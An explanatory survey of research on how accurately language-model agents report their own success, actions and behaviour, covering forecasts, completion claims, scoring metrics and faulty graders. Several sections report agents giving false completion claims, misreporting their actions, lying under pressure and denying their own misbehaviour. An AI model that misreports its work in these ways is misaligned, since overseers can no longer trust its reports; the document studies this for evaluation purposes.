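# How accurately language-model agents report on themselves, in training-time and formal evaluation

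## What agents say about themselves, and the two settings in which it is checked

A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that uses tools to act over many steps. Software around the model gives it a task, carries out each action it chooses (opening a file, running a command, searching the web) and returns the result. This repeats until the model stops or runs out of time. Because the model also writes ordinary prose, people can ask it whether it will complete the task, whether it has completed it, what it did along the way and how it tends to behave. A self-report is any statement an agent makes about its own success, actions or behaviour. Researchers score it against the ground truth, which is the same fact measured without relying on what the agent says.

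### Four kinds of self-report

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a billing program that rounds some invoices incorrectly. Before starting, the agent writes, "I have an 80% chance of getting every test to pass." This is an outcome forecast, a stated probability of success. An agent can also make or revise a forecast partway through the task, or estimate after its last action how likely it is to have succeeded. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a study of agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, collected estimates at all three stages because an agent knows different things at each.

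When an agent stops, it might write, "I have fixed the rounding bug." This is a completion claim, a yes-or-no statement with no probability attached. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, extract such claims from an agent's last message by pattern matching. They then rerun the benchmark's grader on the saved output and compare the claim with the new verdict. Comparing the claim with the recorded score would be less reliable, because a mismatch could come from a grading error.

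The same closing message may also say, "I changed one function, ran all 212 tests and edited no other file." This is an account of work done, and it can be false even when the completion claim is true, for example if the repair works but the agent never ran the tests. An account can also omit most of what happened even if every sentence in it is true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, distinguish three records that a coding agent leaves: its stated plan, the log of its tool calls, and its final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software writes the log, so the log can be used to check the other two.

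Finally, the developer might ask what the agent would do if it could not repair the program without altering the tests, and the agent might answer, "I would stop and ask you nine times out of ten." This is a behavioural self-prediction. Because it describes a tendency, a single run cannot confirm or refute it, and someone has to put the agent in that situation repeatedly and count how often it stops and asks. Such predictions can differ widely from observed behaviour. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about their working habits, ten times each. In 96.4% of the responses, the models chose the option that they openly admit a mistake when correcting themselves, but the average observed frequency of that behaviour was 22.9%.

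### Why people rely on self-reports

Checking an agent's work takes time, especially after long runs. The 5,851 coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed contain 355,942 tool calls, about 65 per session with any tool use. Few developers read that much. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with seventeen developers, who described overseeing agents through spot checks and rules of thumb. In practice, people often decide whether to look further based on the agent's summary.

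For behavioural self-predictions, another reason is that a direct test may not exist. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, point out that behavioural evaluations cover only a small fraction of the settings a model may meet in use, and that long, tool-using interactions with several parties are expensive to build and hard to measure faithfully. Nobody would want to stage some situations for real, such as giving an agent live access to a company's payments. If a model could reliably describe its own conduct in such settings, that would be very useful.

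A language model's fluency is a poor guide to whether it can report accurately on itself. Ackerman (2025) argues in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* that a language model has learned from a large share of all human writing, including people's descriptions of their own minds. It can therefore produce convincing introspection by drawing on those texts, whatever is going on inside it.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted failures that people had described after delegating work to agents. In 679 cases, or 10.3%, the agent misreported its own actions. One agent, for example, left one of 15 files untouched but reported otherwise. In another 3.1%, the agent made wrong statements about its own tools or capabilities. Both percentages are shares of the failures people described, so they don't show how often agents in general make these errors.

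### Accuracy and honesty

Suppose the agent reports that it has fixed the billing program, but the program still rounds wrongly. The agent may have been ignorant of the error because it ran every test it had and they all passed, but none covered the failing case. It may have been careless, running no tests and reporting success anyway. Or its log may show a failed test despite the report of success, which would be deception if the agent registered the failure and meant to mislead. All three count as the same error in an accuracy score, but they need different fixes. Better tests help against ignorance, for example, but don't prevent deception.

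*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lying from being inaccurate. Let *T* be the fact, *B* what the model believes and *S* what it states. A lie is a statement with *S* ≠ *B*, made so that the listener will take *S* as true. The paper calls a model inaccurate when *B* ≠ *T*. The accuracy of a self-report, however, depends on whether *S* matches *T*, regardless of *B*. An agent with a mistaken belief can therefore give a false report honestly, or happen to give a true one while lying.

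Ren and colleagues obtained *S* by giving models a prompt that pressed them to say something false about a fact. They then obtained *B* by asking neutral questions about the same fact several times, counting only consistent answers as beliefs. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). Carelessness fits the scheme less well, since an agent that never looked at the test results may have no belief about them. Ren and colleagues record missing beliefs separately and do not count them as lies.

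When an agent reports on its own run, it is harder to tell whether it believes what it says. Sediqin and colleagues call a completion claim a lie when a fresh grading proves that the run failed, but they state that this shows only that the report was false, not whether the agent knew. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), researchers ask one of two agents, after they interact, whether it said anything it believed was false at the time. Because the agent may not admit every lie, the false claims it admits were lies give a lower bound on deliberate deception, and the rest give an upper bound on hallucination, meaning falsehood without intent.

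A confession is also a self-report, however, and can be wrong. In 2,768 transcripts, an agent admitted to a falsehood although the checker had flagged none. The researchers reviewed the statements each agent had listed and found no verifiable falsehood in 1,973 of those transcripts (71%). For most purposes, then, checking self-reports measures their accuracy, and judging an agent's honesty requires separate evidence about what it knew.

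### Two early experiments

Research on whether models can judge themselves began with single questions, before agents were in wide use. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one procedure, the model answered a question, then read its answer and gave a probability that it was true. With no worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities tended to be near 50% whatever the answer. With twenty examples, they came reasonably close to calibration, meaning that answers rated 70% likely to be true are right about 70% of the time.

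The other procedure, an early form of the outcome forecast, asked for a probability before the model had answered. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model to estimate, from the question alone, what share were right. On new trivia questions the estimates were well calibrated, and a randomly chosen question the model could answer received a higher estimate than one it could not 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On a story-completion test not used in training, the figure fell to 61%. Training on more kinds of task raised it to 85%, but calibration on unfamiliar tasks was often poor.

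A model might predict whether it will answer correctly just by recognising hard questions, with no knowledge of itself. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two models of the same design, trained on different data, and looked only at trivia questions that one answered correctly and the other did not. Model A's estimates of its chance of answering correctly averaged 0.463 on the questions only it could answer and 0.408 on those only model B could answer. Model B's estimates averaged 0.477 on the questions only it could answer and 0.409 on model A's. These differences of about six percentage points show that each model's estimates carried some information about that model in particular, but most of what the models had learned applied to both.

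In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to predict properties of the answers they would give in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model on the first model's recorded behaviour and had it predict the same properties of the first model's answers. If the first model had only its behaviour to go on, the two should do about equally well. The first model did better, and Binder and colleagues took this as a sign of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. The method worked on simple tasks but failed when the answers were long or the tasks were new.

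*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds that the ability came from fine-tuning, and that a model could achieve the result by silently working out its answer and reading off the property, without monitoring its own states in any richer sense. Later tests have narrowed the result, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

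### Training-time and formal evaluation

Developers check self-reports in two settings. Training-time evaluation means checks on a model while its developers are still training or tuning it. At intervals they save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and put it through a small set of tasks to see whether things are going the right way. Formal evaluation means a test of one fixed model on held-out tasks, which played no part in its development, with the rules for grading and analysis set beforehand. The usual differences are these:

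| | Training-time evaluation | Formal evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Few and short, often the same at every checkpoint | Held-out, and closer to the intended use |
| Grader | Cheap and automatic | Slower and stricter |
| Model version | A checkpoint that further training will replace | The fixed model under test |
| Number of runs | Often tens | Often hundreds or more |
| Use of the results | They guide the next choice | They support a conclusion |

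Both settings are separate from the training reward, the score that training optimizes. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Training-time evaluation exists partly to catch such cases.

Published model reports divide evaluation in the same way, though for general skills rather than self-reports. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an easy suite of tasks for decisions made with little compute, a main suite for decisions about the final training run, and four held-out benchmarks to guard against overfitting, meaning choices that help only on the familiar tests. The previous generation's report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), urges all developers to declare which tasks guided development and which were held out. Without that declaration, outsiders cannot tell which column of the table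 a published score belongs in.

*EvoLM* (2025) compared small models that had completed a full training schedule with checkpoints taken from a longer run after the same amount of text, and the checkpoints did not match the finished models. A self-report score from a checkpoint taken halfway through training may likewise not apply to the finished model that people use.

The last row of the table shows the most important difference. Once a team has chosen a prompt or a checkpoint because it scored well, that score is no longer an independent estimate of how well the choice will do. To handle this, Blandfort and Pawar split the conditions in their behavioural evaluations into two parts. They used one part to choose the wording and settings of their questions, wrote down their claims, and only then scored the other part, once.

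Any score, in either setting, comes from a particular batch or stretch of runs, which this report calls an evaluation window (not a standard term in the field). A window might be 36 runs at one checkpoint or a complete formal test. Windows of different sizes can rank the same models differently. Verma reports a ranking that changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. Even a single task can give different results from one run to the next. Sediqin and colleagues ran five agent configurations five times on each of 108 professional tasks, without changing the set-up between runs. Depending on the configuration, between 18% and 46% of the tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail.

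## Choosing the question, the ground truth and the score

Anyone who measures self-reports has to decide what to ask the agent, what to compare its answers with and how to score the comparison. The same agent can look well informed or badly overconfident depending on these decisions, so readers need to know them before interpreting a score.

### When to ask, and in which conversation

An outcome forecast made before a run can prevent a hopeless attempt. During the run, a forecast can help a supervisor decide when to step in, and afterwards it can help decide whether a person should review the result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts at each of these stages on 100 programming tasks and controlled what the forecasting agent could see. Before the attempt, the agent could read the task and the existing code but could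 not run or change anything, because a half-finished solution of its own might have anchored its estimate. During the attempt, it saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the proposed code changes (the patch) and could explore the patched program.

These forecasts came from a fresh agent running on the same model as the agent that did the work, so they measure what the model can infer from the evidence it is given. *EmbodiedMonitor* instead questioned the working agent, which could still see its earlier actions, its reasons for them and its earlier forecasts. That is closer to asking a worker for a progress report, but an early answer can influence later ones. Its agents kept the same forecast of the final outcome from one report to the next 87.5% of the time, which could reflect either a stable situation or a tendency to stay consistent with earlier answers.

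Asking in a new conversation can also change whose work the model seems to be judging. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) cites an experiment in which a chat model gave one of its own answers a lower confidence when the prompt presented it as the user's. But models don't always favour their own work. In a comparison by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates were 23 percentage points higher for its own patches than for other models' patches, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points above its own. The choice of setting depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. For the agent repairing the billing program, asking in the same conversation measures the statement a user would read, while asking in a new one measures whether a second copy of the model would make a useful reviewer.

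### A probability, a yes or no, or a comparison

A completion claim is easy to collect and act on, but it doesn't show how sure the agent had to be before making it. One agent may say "done" when it is 60% sure and another only when it is 95% sure.

Models asked for a probability tend to use only a few numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label the sentiment of short texts and state its confidence in each label. The model used eight different values in the test, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. This leaves few places to draw a line between answers to accept and answers to check. A user who set aside the least confident 23.6% of labels would get 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach 98%, the user would have to set aside 39.7%, because there was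 no threshold in between.

The wording of the question can also affect the score. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 10, or a percentage) and asked for either a "probability" or a "confidence". Stated confidence shifted with these changes, though less so in larger models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that calibration generally worsened when models wrote a bare number instead of choosing from a set of confidence ranges. If a team changes the wording between two checkpoints, the score may therefore change because of the wording rather than the model.

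Some researchers compute confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of its answer, instead of asking the model how confident it is. This measure is no steadier. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five models fixed and changed only the text placed before each answer when computing its probability. With only the question before it, a correct answer received a higher score than a wrong one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the prompt that had produced the answer, this rose to 76%. The models' stated confidence scored 70% on the same answers, so the choice of preceding text determined which method looked better.

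A tester can also ask for a comparison, such as which of two tasks the agent is more likely to complete. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) argues that a model with no training examples may struggle to tell 85% confidence from 90%, but can more easily judge which of two questions it is surer of, and that many such judgments together give a ranking. For behavioural self-predictions, Blandfort and Pawar found that directly stated rates had an average correlation of only 0.04 with measured behaviour, against 0.22 for paired comparisons. One likely reason is that a direct question, unlike a comparison, requires the model to admit how often it misbehaves, and on some topics models almost always denied misbehaving. A comparison gives only an order, though, so it cannot show whether an agent would delete a user's files in 2% of cases or in 40%. Testers should also swap the order of the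 two options on half the runs, as Blandfort and Pawar did, in case the model favours whichever comes first.

### What to compare the answer with

The ground truth should match what the agent was asked. When an agent claims to have completed a software task, the ground truth usually comes from hidden tests, which are programs that run on the finished work and that the agent never sees. These tests can miss faults their author did not think to test for, and can reject a correct solution that differs from the one their author had in mind.

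For tasks such as booking a flight, a grader can inspect the final state of a database or simulator. This evidence is hard to fake, whereas an agent can write that it cancelled a booking without cancelling it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes graders automatically, therefore gives the final state priority over the conversation. One of the paper's cases is a successful banking run with the step that logged the customer's identity check removed. One automatically written grader still passed the run because the agent had asked for the customer's date of birth and the customer had given it. A grader that looked only for the database record correctly failed the run.

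A state comparison is a weak check when the correct outcome is no change. Zhang and colleagues checked 146 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. On 24 of them, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, and an agent that did nothing received full marks on 23 of those. On another 33 tasks, the official grader accepted at least one near miss, such as a run that skipped a required step. If an agent falsely claimed success on one of those runs, its report would be scored as accurate.

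Logs can be used to check an agent's account of what it did, but they are less reliable for checking the results. *EmbodiedMonitor* made some actions fail without an error message, so the agent might tell the simulator to close a door and the door would stay open. Someone reading only the list of commands would conclude that the door was closed. The benchmark therefore scores progress from the simulator's state as well as the action log, and it gives the agent no access to either.

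The ground truth for a behavioural self-prediction is a rate counted over repeated runs, and a few runs are not enough. If an agent stops to ask in half of all cases, there is about a 19% chance that it will ask at most once in five runs, which would make an accurate prediction of 50% look badly wrong.

When a program can't check a requirement, testers often have another language model judge the result, but the judge can make errors too. Zhang and colleagues tested the judge of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use with 500 tasks. With the judge's randomness setting at zero, they gave it identical material twice, and it changed its verdict on 72 tasks. It also rejected 47 correct answers that differed from the reference only in wording.

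### When the grader is wrong

SWE-bench Verified shows how unreliable a widely used grader can be. It contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent has to repair a fault from a description, and hidden tests taken mostly from the original human repair determine whether it has succeeded. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked functions that the description did not mention.

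In one problem, from the code-checking tool Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description doesn't include that name, so a correct fix fails immediately if the agent gives the function a different name. If the agent then reports that it fixed the fault, that accurate report is scored as a false claim.

The audit covered problems on which a strong model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500, not counting any flaws in the 362 that the engineers did not review. Even a smaller error rate matters. If the tests rejected one in ten correct repairs, an agent that claimed success only when its repair was correct would still have a tenth of its claims counted as false.

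*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that wrong answer keys make agents look overconfident. It uses the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of them, so the paper compares results on all 50 tasks with results on the other 26. The agents' stated confidence matched their success noticeably better on those 26.

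Graders also accept faulty work. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed the old ones, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Weak tests cause false claims of success to be scored as true, and they penalise an agent that admits its repair is incomplete. But stricter tests are not always more accurate. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that Yu and colleagues first had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of the 500 problems, because those tests depended on how the human repair worked.

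OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken because their tests are too strict or too lax. Kaddour and colleagues took their 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. After reviewing the finished patches, GPT-5.2 Codex gave an average 73% chance of success, but 35% of the patches passed. If about 30 of the 100 tasks were broken, and every one of them had wrongly failed a correct patch, the true success rate would be about 65%. Grader error could therefore account for at most about 30 points of the 38-point gap. For Gemini 3 Pro, which forecast 77% and achieved 22%, it could account for at most about 30 of 55 points.

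A tester can catch many such errors before scoring any agent. Zhang and colleagues required a grader to accept the reference solution, reject some wrong attempts and give the same verdicts on three runs. They also resolved by hand every case where a verdict differed from the one they had intended. This last step is worth the time. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which had coding agents rebuild old software, describes 28 defects in its graders, 24 of which denied credit for correct work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

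### Scoring yes-or-no reports

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 200 runs, of which 140 succeed and 60 fail, and it ends each run by reporting success or failure.

| | Run succeeded | Run failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent claimed success | 133 (*a*) | 42 (*b*) | 175 |
| Agent reported failure | 7 (*c*) | 18 (*d*) | 25 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 (*N*) |

Accuracy is the share of all reports that are right:

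accuracy = (*a* + *d*) / *N* = 151 / 200 = 75.5%

Claim precision is the share of claimed successes that are real:

claim precision = *a* / (*a* + *b*) = 133 / 175 = 76%

The failure disclosure rate is the share of real failures that the agent reports as failures:

failure disclosure rate = *d* / (*b* + *d*) = 18 / 60 = 30%

An accuracy of 75.5% may sound respectable, but 70% of the runs succeeded, so a program that printed "success" after every run would be right 70% of the time. The skill score subtracts what such a rule would achieve. With *s* for the base rate of success,

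skill = accuracy − the larger of *s* and 1 − *s* = 75.5% − 70% = 5.5 percentage points

A score of zero means the reports are no better than knowing the base rate alone, and a negative score means they are worse. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) uses this kind of score because a model whose answers change in only 5% of cases could reach 95% accuracy by always predicting no change.

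Claim precision has the same weakness as accuracy. When this agent claims success, the chance that the run succeeded rises only from 70% to 76%, which is little help in deciding whether to check. The failure disclosure rate doesn't depend directly on how common failures are, and it shows the problem most clearly, since the agent concealed or overlooked 42 of its 60 failures. But an agent could reach 100% disclosure by reporting failure every time, so the rate of false failure reports is also needed. This agent wrongly reported failure on 7 of its 140 successes, or 5%.

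Some runs end without a clear claim. The tester should decide beforehand whether to count these runs as wrong or leave them out, because leaving them out makes an agent look more accurate if it often makes no clear claim on hard tasks.

### Scoring probabilities

For outcome forecasts, let *p*ᵢ be the stated probability for run *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The Brier score is the average squared error:

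Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the run succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. An agent minimises its expected score by stating the probability it believes. Always stating the base rate *s* gives a score of *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.21 when 70% of runs succeed, so a forecaster that scores above 0.21 on those runs has no skill.

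Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration alone. The tester sorts forecasts into groups, often ten, covering 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For each group *k*, containing *n*ₖ forecasts, the tester takes the gap between the average forecast *f*ₖ and the observed share of successes *o*ₖ, and then averages the gaps by group size:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*o*ₖ − *f*ₖ|

If the agent forecasts 80% on a group of runs and 60% of them succeed, that group contributes a gap of 0.2.

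Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simpler meaning than its name suggests. Pair every successful run with every failed run and count how often the success received the higher forecast, with half a point for a tie:

AUROC = (pairs with the success higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A score of 1 means that every success received a higher forecast than every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Ties matter because models repeat the same few numbers. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no half point for ties, so an agent that answers 95% every time would score 0 instead of the usual 0.5.

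Other scores that depend on thresholds can mislead in similar ways. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five ways of obtaining confidence, using a curve that shows accuracy as a user rejects more of the least confident answers. The method that sampled several answers and measured their agreement ranked first when they joined the curve's points with straight lines, but last when they drew steps. They recommend steps, which assume no thresholds beyond those in the data.

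### Why calibration and discrimination come apart

Calibration concerns the size of the forecasts, while discrimination concerns their order. Two constructed forecasters show the difference, again on runs of which 70% succeed. A constant forecaster gives every run a 70% chance of success. Its ECE is a perfect 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it cannot help anyone choose which runs to check. An inflated forecaster gives 99% to every run that succeeds and 91% to every run that fails. Its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is about 0.27 because its forecasts average 97%. Its Brier score is 0.25, worse than the constant forecaster's 0.21, even though someone who learned that 91% meant failure could use it to find every failure.

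Testers can often correct inflated forecasts by fitting a curve that maps stated probabilities to observed success rates, then applying it to later forecasts. A curve that always rises keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it cannot improve discrimination. Kaddour and colleagues applied such a correction to GPT-5.2 Codex's forecasts after the run. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC of the original forecasts was only 0.58. The corrected forecasts were right on average but were still little help in predicting which patches would fail.

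Changing the question can have the same effect. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 Codex to search for bugs before estimating, its forecasts fell by 12 percentage points on failed patches and by 11 on successful ones. ECE improved to 0.30 but AUROC did not, because the instruction made the model more pessimistic without making it better at telling failed patches from successful ones.

*EmbodiedMonitor* contains an even starker case. After each action, agents judged whether the task had moved forward, moved back or stayed the same, and stated their confidence. Gemini 3.8 Flash's confidence was barely better than chance at separating its right judgments from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.53). After correction, all its confidence values fell into one group, whose average almost exactly matched the share of judgments it got right. This gave a nearly perfect ECE of 0.0003, even though the confidence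 values carried almost no information about whether any particular judgment was right.

The two have also changed differently as models have improved. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent ones. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, a benchmark of research and web-browsing tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary from the same project, concludes that testers must measure both. Which matters more depends on the use. A manager needs calibration to estimate how many of next month's 1,000 tasks will fail, but needs discrimination to choose which tasks to inspect if there is only time for 50.

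If a tester computes AUROC on reports pooled from many runs, an agent can score well just by being less confident on hard tasks. Computing AUROC for each run and averaging the results tests whether the agent can tell when, during a run, its judgment is wrong. A supervisor deciding when to interrupt needs this within-run score. On judgments of current progress in *EmbodiedMonitor*, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.89 with all runs pooled but 0.80 within runs.

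### How good a score could be

For behavioural self-predictions, the usual score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across a set of situations. Even a perfect predictor would score below 1, because the measured rates contain random error. The noise ceiling is the expected score of a perfect predictor.

Let the reliability *R* be the share of the variation in measured rates that comes from real differences between situations. A tester can estimate it by measuring every situation twice and correlating the two sets of results, since the random errors in one set have nothing to do with those in the other. A perfect predictor knows the true rates, and their correlation with one set of measured rates is

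noise ceiling = √*R*

Blandfort and Pawar estimate *R* by simulating repeated measurements. They discard cases where *R* is below 0.5, a value that corresponds to a ceiling of about 0.71.

The noise ceiling depends largely on the number of runs. In a hypothetical example, an agent's true rates average 50% and vary between situations with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The ceiling is about 0.71 with ten runs per situation and about 0.91 with fifty. A self-prediction score of 0.5 would therefore be 71% of the ceiling with ten runs, but only 55% with fifty.

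## Testing an agent's forecasts and claims of its own success

How accurately agents report their own success depends a lot on the test. On one set of programming tasks, three models reviewed finished work and put its chance of success at 61% to 77% on average, but only 22% to 35% of it passed. On a set of mathematical proofs, more than 99% of the recorded reports from nine models were correct. A likely reason for the difference is that the agents writing proofs could check them with nearly the same software as the grader. Most of the models in the second test were also newer, but that can't fully explain the difference, because other recent models have been badly overconfident.

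### Forecasts on large programming tasks

The programming results come from Kaddour and colleagues. Solutions to their tasks changed an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. The agents making the forecasts could read the code but couldn't run it.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
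| Average forecast after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after searching for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after searching for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All nine average forecasts were well above the actual success rate. Faulty tests in the benchmark may account for part of the difference, but the errors were very one-sided. Of the forecasts for failed tasks, 62% gave a chance of success of 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks gave a chance below 30%.

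On 87% of the tasks, all three models agreed before the run on whether success was more likely than failure, but these shared predictions were right only 13% of the time. Their agreement didn't indicate accuracy because they had the same bias.

### Forecasts made with less information

For all three models, AUROC was higher for forecasts made before the run than for those made after it, even though the later forecaster could see the finished patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the patch anchors the reviewer. The agent has to think about what makes the task difficult when there is no solution yet, but afterwards it can read sensible-looking code and conclude that the problem is solved.

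One task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. The agent that saw only the task gave a 45% chance of success. It said the main risk was not knowing the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software the feature depends on. The agent that reviewed the finished patch thought the logic was sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. A finished patch has to use some name for the setting, and a wrong guess can look as convincing as the right one. A reviewer running on the same model as the author may also have the same gaps in its knowledge, which would make the error harder for it to notice.

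But the evidence that less information helps is weak. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the run and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. None of the three differences is statistically significant, and three independent comparisons would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. The safer conclusion is that seeing the finished patch did not noticeably help the models tell good work from bad.

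### What changes when the reviewer looks for bugs

Searching for bugs before giving a forecast made GPT-5.2 Codex more pessimistic but no better at telling good patches from bad. The other two models became somewhat better at this, and AUROC rose for both. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts fell by 18 percentage points on failed patches and 5 points on successful ones, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 16 and 8 points. One would expect a larger fall on failed patches if the search was finding real faults.

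For example, in a task from the online library catalogue OpenLibrary, the patch added a missing identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success because the change followed the pattern of the existing code. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further and found that a later function would leave the new field out of the result. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

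The differences for Gemini and Claude could still be due to chance (*p* = 0.18 and 0.09). The longer review also cost 52 cents per patch instead of 23. Someone who only needs better average forecasts can correct them using past results, as described earlier, without paying for the search. The search is worth its cost only if it identifies particular patches that fail, so a tester should measure its effect on successes and failures separately.

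### Forecasts that change during the work

Kaddour and colleagues found that agents became less confident during a run whether it was going well or badly. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was 10 points below its real success rate. It fell by 46 points on runs that later succeeded and by 38 on runs that failed. A supervisor who used sharp drops to decide which runs to stop early would therefore have stopped many that were going to succeed. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 a quarter of the way through to 0.64 at the halfway point.

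In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the agent working on a task, rather than a fresh one, to estimate its chance of eventually fixing the bug after every command it ran. They told the agent that its score depended on the accuracy of these estimates and not on solving the task. They tested ten model configurations from OpenAI and Anthropic on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

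All ten configurations were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. For four configurations, AUROC was significantly higher after the agent submitted its solution than after its first command. The Sonnet models quickly became confident on tasks they eventually solved, which improved discrimination early in the run. But their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they eventually failed, and by the later steps discrimination was worse than at the start. Models that could reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

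Claude models' confidence fell during the work in one experiment and rose in the other. The experiments used different model versions, tasks and instructions. In one, a fresh agent made the forecast after reading another agent's partial work, while in the other the agent doing the work made it. It is therefore unclear which difference mattered. Anyone planning to use such forecasts to stop runs early would need to test them with the model and setup they intend to use.

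### Accepting or declining risky work

Forecasts matter most when an agent acts on them. Barkan and colleagues therefore created a game in which a model could accept or decline each of nine small programming contracts. It earned $1 for each correct program and lost $1 for each incorrect one. Before each decision, the model could see its earlier decisions and results, and it had to state its chance of success.

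The contracts came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python exercises. Barkan and colleagues had already tested the models' forecasts on the whole set. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which exercises they would solve. For the game, the researchers used 271 exercises that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They built 512 games, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable contracts. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 per game.

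GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more often, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, which is the ideal share. Its AUROC didn't rise, so it remained slightly better than chance at telling which contracts it could complete, but its profit rose because it began turning down the least promising ones. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned considerably more by the end. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even though the instructions warned that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

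Barkan and colleagues then asked whether the models' decisions followed from their stated probabilities. If a model's chance of success is *p*, its expected profit from a contract is

*p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $1 = (2*p* − 1) × $1

A model that cares only about average profit should accept whenever *p* is above 50%. For each level of earnings so far, the researchers found the cut-off in *p* that best predicted whether the model would accept. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all decisions, which suggests that the model's decisions were in line with the probabilities it stated. The poor decisions came mainly from forecasts that were too high.

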